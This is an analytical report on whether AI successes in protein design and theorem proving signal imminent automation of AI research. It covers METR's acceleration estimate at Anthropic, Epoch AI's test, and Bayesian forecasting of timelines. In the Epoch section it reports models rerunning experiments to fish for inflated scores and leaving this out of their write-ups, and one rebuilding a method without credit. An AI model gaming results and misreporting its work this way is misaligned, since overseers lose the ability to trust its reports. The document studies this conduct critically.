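Claude got the August results by running specialist programs that protein designers already use, following a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (some 20,000 words), so the results owe less to general reasoning than they first seem to. In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Horsman (2026) thinks perhaps a couple of thousand people in the world could have written the prompt. It covered which tools to use, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. Little of this was secret, but much of it had been scattered across methods sections, Slack messages and conversations over coffee.

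The scoring program that Anthropic's staff specified in the prompt may have mattered more than anything Claude decided. *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026) draws on a video by the biochemist Brandon Frenz to explain how Claude could beat human designers with the same tools. The prompt told Claude to score its designs with ESMFold2, a program only a few months old that is faster and more accurate than its rivals. The results of the two Claude models fit this explanation. Given the same instructions, they performed similarly when designing for all the targets in one session, with Mythos Preview reaching 26.7% and Opus 4.8 reaching 22.6%, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. The Next Web notes that Opus 4.8 also succeeded on one target, TNFα, where Mythos Preview failed.

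The lack of a written record was a real obstacle, and people had to write the missing material themselves. They only had to do this once, because Anthropic published the prompt and anyone can now give it to a model. Horsman concludes that a person may no longer need five years in the field to use its tools competently. In other fields, somebody would first have to write down what the specialists know, and some of that knowledge may be manual skill.

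OpenAI's November test is better evidence for transfer, despite the lower hit rate. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of the binders using reasoning and ordinary code, without a specialist design program. For the target IL-7Rα, it first proposed how the binder and target might interact, then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. Specialist programs still turned the shapes into sequences of amino acids and picked the candidates to test, as 凤凰网 points out. On MotifBench, a computer test of building a protein around a fixed fragment, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's best internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

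Ouyang is sceptical of this kind of result in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*. Ouyang tested whether Mythos 5.1 could predict a protein's shape the way a human expert would, monitored its reasoning for signs of memorization, and concluded that it was remembering known proteins. OpenAI acknowledges that memory may have affected some of its computer tests, and its models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence. Laboratory tests of new proteins are stronger evidence, because a design that nobody had made before isn't in the training data. But VEGF-A and PD-L1 are heavily studied drug targets, and a model may well remember how other proteins attach to them.

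### The price of an experiment

In the scorpion project, Claude produced 318,484 designs in 64 hours from one prompt and four follow-ups. EconoTimes' *Citrini Says Lab Costs Nearly Triple Computing in Claude Protein Test* (2026) reports that Citrini Research, an investment research firm, paid $49,997 for computing and just under $150,000 for laboratory work on 211 designs. Claude had chosen 180 of them, and researchers added the other 31.

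Each design cost about 16 cents to generate and about $710 to test. Testing all of them would have cost about $226 million, so only one in 1,500 was tested in the laboratory. In mathematics, a company can have Lean check every formal proof its model writes. For these designs, Claude had to use computer scores to guess which would work, and 194 of the 211 tested didn't meet Anthropic's standard.

A proof is finished once Lean accepts it, but a binder that sticks to a toxin in a laboratory test may not help someone who has been stung. The tests used laboratory-made toxins, and the researchers still have to find out whether the binders attach to toxin from real venom, block its effects in cells and protect mice.

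Anthropic has made faster progress on the computing side. In August, it let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target, which paid for about 2,500 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says that most protein designers can't afford this. An internal model then rewrote more than 30 of the programs that biologists use, making them about four times as fast on average, in just under four weeks. Anthropic estimates that human engineers would normally need weeks for a job like this. In an earlier round, Claude sped up seven programs in days. The work suits AI well because one can check a faster program by comparing its output with that of the old one.

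But computing was only a quarter of the scorpion budget. If all of it had been four times cheaper, the project would have cost $162,500 instead of $200,000, a saving of 19%. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that did the testing, argues that AI will have to work with automated laboratories and learn from their measurements. Adaptyv sells that service, so it has an interest in saying this, but the accounts support it. Anthropic has previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment directly, which would save technicians' time but wouldn't make cells grow faster.

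### What instant reasoning would save

The same arithmetic applies to time. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 40 weeks of reasoning and 60 of experiments. If AI makes the reasoning instant, the project still takes 60 weeks, so it runs about 1.7 times as fast (100/60). If AI makes the reasoning only ten times faster, the project takes 64 weeks, so any further speedup in reasoning can save at most 4 more weeks.

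If reasoning takes up a share p of a project's time, making it instant speeds up the project by a factor of 1/(1 − p), which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For a project that is 95% reasoning, the factor is 20. In pure mathematics p is close to 1, which is one reason a problem can stay open for 47 years and then be solved in a few weeks. In field geology and cell biology p is lower, so researchers can't expect a similar speedup from the same model.

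This calculation holds the experiments fixed, but a better reasoner might need fewer of them. The binder results give this some support. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one binder, a team has to test 23 designs at a hit rate of 12.5%, which is in the middle of the typical range, but only five at 50%, which Mythos 5.1 nearly reached. If the 60 weeks of experiments shrank in proportion, they would take 13 weeks, and with instant reasoning the project would run seven to eight times faster.

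The reply works best when each experiment depends on the one before. A laboratory usually tests binders in a batch, so testing five instead of 23 saves about $13,000 but little time. Choosing better candidates also doesn't shorten an experiment that is slow in itself, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

Better choices could matter a great deal even there, because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and each failure can waste years. Horsman expects the scarce skill to become deciding which designs to test and judging which results in animals or cells will hold up in people. Those are reasoning problems, so AI might eventually be good at them. The binder tests can't show whether it is, because nobody has yet developed one of these proteins far enough to learn whether it works as a medicine.

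## What the proofs show about automating AI research

Experiments in AI research run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. Most of the results are numbers, and the companies that want to automate the work own both the models and the chips. If AI's ability in mathematics carries over to any other field, it should carry over to AI research, which is the argument's seventh premise. The evidence is also more direct than in biology or physics, because an outside group has measured progress inside one of the two companies that proved VP ≠ VNP.

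### What AI researchers do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering and research. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Four kinds of work are enough to compare AI research with mathematics.

| Kind of work | Example | How to tell whether it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing the code that trains a model | The code runs and passes its tests |
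| Running experiments | Launching a training run and restarting it after a crash | The run finishes and its logs look normal |
| Well-specified optimization | Making a program faster without changing its output | A number that someone chose in advance improves |
| Open-ended choice of ideas | Deciding which new training method deserves a month of computing time | Often unclear until much later |

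Proving VP ≠ VNP is most like well-specified optimization. People had fixed the goal before the models started, and a program could check whether the models had reached it. Some AI research has goals of this kind too, such as lowering pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. A computer can calculate loss, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

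In one way, the proof was harder than lowering a loss. When a loss falls from 2.00 to 1.98, researchers can see they are heading in the right direction, but a half-finished lower bound has no score, and neither does a new research idea. However, the models didn't have to decide whether the question was worth asking or what would count as an answer.

The theorem itself doesn't improve any AI system. It rules out small circuits for the permanent, which neural networks don't need to compute, and proving that one computation must be slow doesn't make another faster. Even OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, which neural networks perform constantly, describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows for very large matrices and may not help at the sizes engineers use. Any effect on AI research has to come from the ability that produced the proofs.

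### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

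METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The result also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,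 writes that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

Faster progress is not necessarily due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if the 80% guess is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

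Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also reports seeing no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

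In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, had said that information about automated AI research came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR's visit was a big improvement on those releases, but readers still have to trust a lot of what METR says without being able to check it.

There are reasons to accept METR's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. METR has also criticized Anthropic even when agreeing with the company's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

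A more important limit is that METR measured how quickly the models are improving only at "well-specified tasks", which have a clear definition of success. Proving a given theorem in Lean is such a task, so the November proofs and METR's estimate partly reflect the same improvement. Neither shows that the models are getting better at choosing research questions.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

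Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's abilities depend on how much computing power went into training it and on how well the training methods use that power. Automated research speeds up only the methods. Suppose better methods used to provide 60% of the progress and extra computing power 40%. For total progress to double from 100 to 200 while computing power still contributes 40, the methods must contribute 160 instead of 60, or improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times.

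Researchers also need computing power to find better methods, because they have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the labour. On that assumption, a company needs about seven times as much labour to find improvements 2.7 times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, and Cotra settles on a speedup of very roughly ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve.

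A tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with AI that only helps with coding. By Amdahl's law, researchers can work ten times as fast only if the tasks AI doesn't speed up used to take at most a tenth of their time. So if people still choose all the ideas unaided, either they used to spend very little of their time choosing them or the tenfold figure is too high. The staff reports don't show which is true. METR noted in its May review that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of question.

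### The code Claude writes and the research it leads

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure was 80% in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineering is clearly the most automated of the four kinds of work, but the code figures are a poor guide to the pace of research.

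In July, METR (2026) worked out two possible explanations for an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, in which case researchers would have had about as much code as they could use and spent the time they saved on other work. Or AI might have sped up coding far less, while extra code was so valuable that it was worth producing much more of it. We can't tell which is right from the amount of code alone. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's staff had trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude wrote it, so reviewing had become the slow step.

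The share of research that AI leads is more useful to a forecaster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision. Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is a weakness because models have overstated the value of AI research in at least one careful test. The increase is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, if the raters applied the same standard in both months. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

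### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

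In October, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy allows this, but it means that the announcement is a forecast from people who have seen the unredacted data, rather than a second measurement alongside METR's. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers an earlier date, 15 July, and finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had then were already past its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

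### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

OpenAI set two public goals in the autumn of 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements" and reported "strong progress" towards the second.

OpenAI defines an "intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is believable on that definition. In the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol handled much of the final stage of training for a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, given a short prompt, Sol picked the training configuration and the chips and ran the script. An OpenAI employee,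 Jason Liu, later clarified that Sol hadn't come up with everything itself.

OpenAI's other numbers are harder to interpret. By mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). The Rundown AI, a newsletter, objects that this figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they do. It adds that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, and that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

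OpenAI has met the intern goal by its own definition and measurements. The definition covers engineering, running experiments and well-specified optimization, but not open-ended research. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Two tests of complete research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a model can invent a training method by itself. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that people had recently published and the tested models had never seen.

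*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, which gives models more to learn from when they train on code and mathematics problems. A model usually gets a single number per attempt, such as 1 if its program works and 0 if it fails. A 0 doesn't show which of two hundred lines was wrong. SDPO also uses the error message. It computes what the model would have been more likely to write with the message in its input, then trains the model to write that without the message.

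Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the same starting point and 3,000 GPU-hours each, equivalent to one chip running for four months. Neither model had internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and continue until it succeeded or gave up.

Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. According to the full report by Owen (2026), also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Fable 5 achieved 2%, which in practice means that its method didn't work.

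Fable 5 and Sol had both rerun nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts showed that both models knew this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

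While Epoch was working on the test, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short of the published gain even when Epoch gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, in addition to not coming up with it themselves.

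This is one test with one target, and Epoch picked a target it knew had succeeded. A good human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours and no hint of SDPO might well have found nothing as useful. The result is good evidence against full automation in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't show that the models are worse than a typical researcher at having ideas. The false reporting is more worrying, because we would expect a typical researcher who found nothing to admit it.

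Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on, so the agents could not have memorized the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had studied the questions assessed the results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. But Epoch also found competent engineering and poor research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they contain only narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

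### Whether the tested models were simply too old

Epoch tested older models than the ones that proved VP ≠ VNP. GPT-5.6 Sol dates from June, when METR (2026) published an evaluation of it. OpenAI dates its proof to 6 November, and both companies used unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Nobody has published results on Epoch's test for any of these unreleased models, and they might do much better.

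The models' age can't be the whole explanation, though. In July, Levent Alpöge used Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and two teams of cryptographers used Sol Ultra, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, to solve a problem that a person had failed to solve. The gap between mathematics and AI research therefore existed within the same generation of models. Human guidance may explain part of it, because the mathematicians redirected their models when necessary, while Epoch's agents worked alone.

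The newest public models still have trouble with judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One of the six, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also the model that Sanjeev Khanna and colleagues credited with the main ideas of their spanning-tree algorithm.

METR found a similar split three days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models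 also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Designing a test of AI is ordinary AI research, and METR's staff do it for a living, so this is more relevant than the philosophy. Their opinion is also the only check on a proposed evaluation, so a laboratory can't train a model on millions of them, because an expert would have to read each one.

### Why a training method can be harder than a famous theorem

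A model's success on a problem depends on whether it can check its progress, as well as on how hard the problem is for people. This helps explain the failures, which otherwise look strange next to the proofs. Specialists had failed to prove Valiant's conjecture for 47 years, while SDPO is one of many improvements to training published in 2026.

In AI research that information is noisy. Suppose a new method raises a model's score from 50% to 52% on a test of 500 questions. If the two scores vary independently, a method with no real effect would beat the old one by at least two points about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need about 5,000 questions to distinguish a real two-point gain from chance with reasonable confidence. Training the same model again from a different random start also changes the score, so they may have to repeat the training run several times.

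Getting this information also takes a lot of compute. If each trial of a training method takes 100 GPU-hours, Epoch's allowance was enough for 30 trials. A laboratory can run a search that succeeds once in a thousand tries when Lean checks the results, but with only 30 trials such a search would have had about a 3% chance of success.

AI research has no equivalent of Lean's kernel to reject a wrong conclusion. Suppose that one idea in twenty helps, that a good idea passes its experiment 80% of the time, and that a useless one passes 5% of the time. Out of a hundred ideas, four good ones and about five useless ones will pass, so more than half of the ideas that pass will be useless. A person or model that builds on them will waste further experiments. A model can also deliberately make this worse by rerunning experiments, as Sol and Fable 5 did, whereas resubmitting a broken proof to Lean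 doesn't get it accepted.

These problems also affect training. Newsroom America points out that rewarding a model for success is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

AI research is still easier to automate than most sciences. A loss is a much better signal than the computer score a biologist gets for a protein, and many experiments finish overnight. This is probably why the company-wide figures look so much better than the results of Epoch and Kirgis. At Anthropic, people can choose the ideas and catch the false results while Claude writes the code, runs the experiments and improves numbers that somebody has defined. That arrangement can speed up research considerably even if a model can't do a whole project alone.

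### Algorithms and computing power

Kaplan's article suggests that ideas matter more to progress than outsiders assumed. He writes that most of the recent growth in what models can do came from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same and added that many used far fewer.

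This makes automated research more important if it works, because a company that depends on algorithms can benefit from a better one as soon as a person or a model produces it. If the company depended on ever larger training runs, it would have to wait for new data centres, however capable its models were.

But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find algorithms by testing them, which takes computing power. Ten thousand experiments of 10²² operations each use as much as one training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a laboratory can use less computing power on its final run and still need all its chips for experiments.

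Researchers disagree about how much this will slow progress. In Cotra's simple model, a hundred times as much research labour with the same number of chips makes discovery ten times as fast. If every idea instead needs a fixed number of GPU-hours, extra labour doesn't speed up discovery once all the chips are busy. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that METR's finding rules out the strongest version of this limit, because Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace without reaching it, but considers it plausible that the limit will appear later. Some algorithms may also be useful only in very large models, and a laboratory can't discover those with small experiments.

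When chips are scarce, researchers can still go faster by rejecting bad ideas before testing them. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are most relevant to this part of AI research, because the models that found them apparently had to discard bad arguments by reasoning alone. If those models can do the same with training methods, a laboratory will get more research done with the same chips. The older models in Epoch's test spent part of their 3,000 GPU-hours rerunning methods that barely worked.

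## How far the proofs should move a forecast

Nobody outside the two companies knows whether the models that proved VP ≠ VNP can also choose good training methods. A forecaster can still use Bayes' rule to work out how much the proofs should change the probability that AI will soon automate AI research.

### Bayes' rule

The likelihood ratio determines how far evidence should move a forecast. It is the probability of the evidence if the forecast is true, divided by its probability if the forecast is false. The odds of a forecast are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

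Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2029. The odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that a proof of Valiant's conjecture in 2026 was twice as likely if this automation happens by the end of 2029 as if it doesn't. The proof then doubles the odds to about 0.86, which raises the probability to about 46%.

A surprising event doesn't necessarily justify changing a forecast. If the proof had a 1% chance whether or not early automation was coming, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a 30% forecast of early automation stays at 30%. An event the forecaster expected can't raise the forecast much. Suppose the proof arrives in 90 of 100 equally likely futures and early automation in 30. Even if all 30 include the proof, they make up only a third of the 90, so the forecast can't rise above about 33%.

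### Successes that share a cause

Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis three days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) writes that it came as a huge surprise even after OpenAI's October release.

Suppose the forecaster gives early automation a 30% chance after accounting for the Riemann hypothesis. Another result of similar standing is now likely either way, say 90% if early automation is coming and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the proof of VP ≠ VNP raises the forecast only to about 33%.

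If no such result had come, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.2 on the same numbers, and the forecast should have fallen to about 18%. The proof had an 83% chance overall, so the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is still 30%. When AI is more likely to succeed than fail, the forecast should therefore fall more after a failure than it rises after a success.

Counting related successes as independent can make a forecaster far too confident. AI settled five central questions in complexity theory between 6 October and 24 November. If a forecaster starts at 30% and doubles the odds for each result, the probability reaches 93%. If the forecaster instead treats the results as related, so that the first doubles the odds and each of the other four multiplies them by 1.125, the probability reaches 58%.

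*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. One of the two, and apparently the same company's models, contributed to both results. Someone who already believes that Anthropic's models are very good at mathematics learns little about biology from the second announcement.

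Repeated proofs help rule out luck. But once a forecaster accepts that AI is good at proving theorems, further proofs are only weak evidence that it is good at anything else.

A forecaster who expects more proofs to shorten their forecast should shorten it now. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* collects the dates by which various people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Everyone in the collection who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, while in 2025 only one person had moved theirs earlier. As the post points out, people who follow Bayes' rule shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change.

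### Two readings of the same proofs

The likelihood ratio depends on how probable the proofs were if AI research stays hard to automate. People disagree more about that probability than about the mathematics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including parts of AI research. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade, though the same process might soon produce uranium that is. On this view the ratio is high, because a world where AI can prove such theorems but can't automate AI research is unlikely to last.

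Williams takes Yudkowsky's view seriously but also considers that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The same models might struggle to plan a wedding. In that case the proofs were quite likely even without early automation of research, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* measures the length of software tasks by how long they take people. At a 50% success rate, AI can handle tasks about 20 times as long when they are easy and cheap to verify as when they come from METR's test suite. The post's author had expected a factor of four and now finds a factor well above 100 plausible. On randomly chosen tasks from AI companies' internal work, the tasks AI can handle are only a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

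For example, a model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks from METR's suite would do equally well on 80-hour tasks when the results are easy to verify, but only on tasks of about 80 minutes to two hours from a company's ordinary work. A forecaster who looked only at the easily verified tasks would overestimate the length of the tasks the model could do for that company by a factor of 40 to 60.

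This supports a low ratio, because a proof of Valiant's conjecture is about as easy to check as the solution to a hard problem can be. But it doesn't support the strongest version of the sceptical view, since the models also do some of the companies' ordinary work. Redwood Research adds that the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company tasks doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

### Chess, Go and protein structure

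Earlier milestones show how accurate conclusions of this kind have been. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a famous move by a Go program in 2016.

People expected chess to reveal the most about machine intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. IBM retired the machine, which could do nothing but play chess.

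Some people saw how little Deep Blue understood and then made the opposite mistake. That summer the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

AlphaGo had learned partly by playing against itself, so its victory in March 2016 seemed likely to lead to more than Deep Blue's had. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis hoped that its general-purpose methods would one day help with problems such as modelling the climate and analysing disease. By the end of 2017 a successor, AlphaZero, had mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. But AlphaZero needed a game with a clear winner that it could play millions of times, and most work isn't like that. The models that now write proofs came from a different line of research,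 which trained networks to predict text. Laboratories later added training by trial and error, the approach AlphaGo had made famous.

Even in Go, being better than the best people didn't make programs reliable. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by using a weakness that other researchers had found with a computer.

In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. The biologist Andrei Lupas told *Nature* that it would change medicine, research and bioengineering. He was right about research. DeepMind and its partners had published more than 200 million predicted structures by 2022, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Medicine has changed more slowly, because knowing a protein's shape is only an early step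 towards a drug, and clinical trials still take years.

After AI succeeded at Go and protein structure prediction, progress spread quickly to tasks with similar data or feedback, such as other board games and other molecules, and much more slowly elsewhere. This is a reason to expect that, after the November proofs, AI will advance further in mathematics and verifiable coding before it automates laboratories.

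But three cases are very few, and they differ from the present one because engineers built Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaFold for one kind of task each. The model that produced the spanning-tree algorithm on the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs also writes software and answers questions about medicine. Given this difference, the fact that Deep Blue led to little else is not enough reason to dismiss the proofs.

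### Forecasts of wider automation

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives the most careful forecasts from before the proofs. Its panel predicted when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. They answered between 20 April and 11 May, shortly before AI disproved the unit-distance conjecture. AGI here means a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as a person.

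The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates make the forecasts sound earlier than they are, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. For experts, an 80% chance that it happens, multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Their chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

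The panel's short-term forecasts soon looked too cautious. The experts also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts could be too cautious about 2026 and still be right about 2050, but their long-term dates deserve less trust than they did in the spring.

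People at the companies expect much faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. The staff know more about unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in those models' success, and people who expected rapid progress may have been more likely to join the company. The November proofs don't settle whether AI can make a Nobel-level discovery, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and respondents may disagree about what "Nobel-level" means.

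The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have revised their dates repeatedly this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little.

Lifland and colleagues made their big forecast revision on 10 November, and METR's report on Anthropic was the most important reason for it. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This means AI roughly good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. Lifland and colleagues now all expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give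 a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

That standard is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet the institute's expert panel gave the institute's own standard only about a 20% chance of being met by 2039. A single theorem could not plausibly be strong enough evidence to close the large gap between the two groups' forecasts. The groups disagree mainly about whether automated research will sharply speed up progress, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP are only indirect evidence about that.

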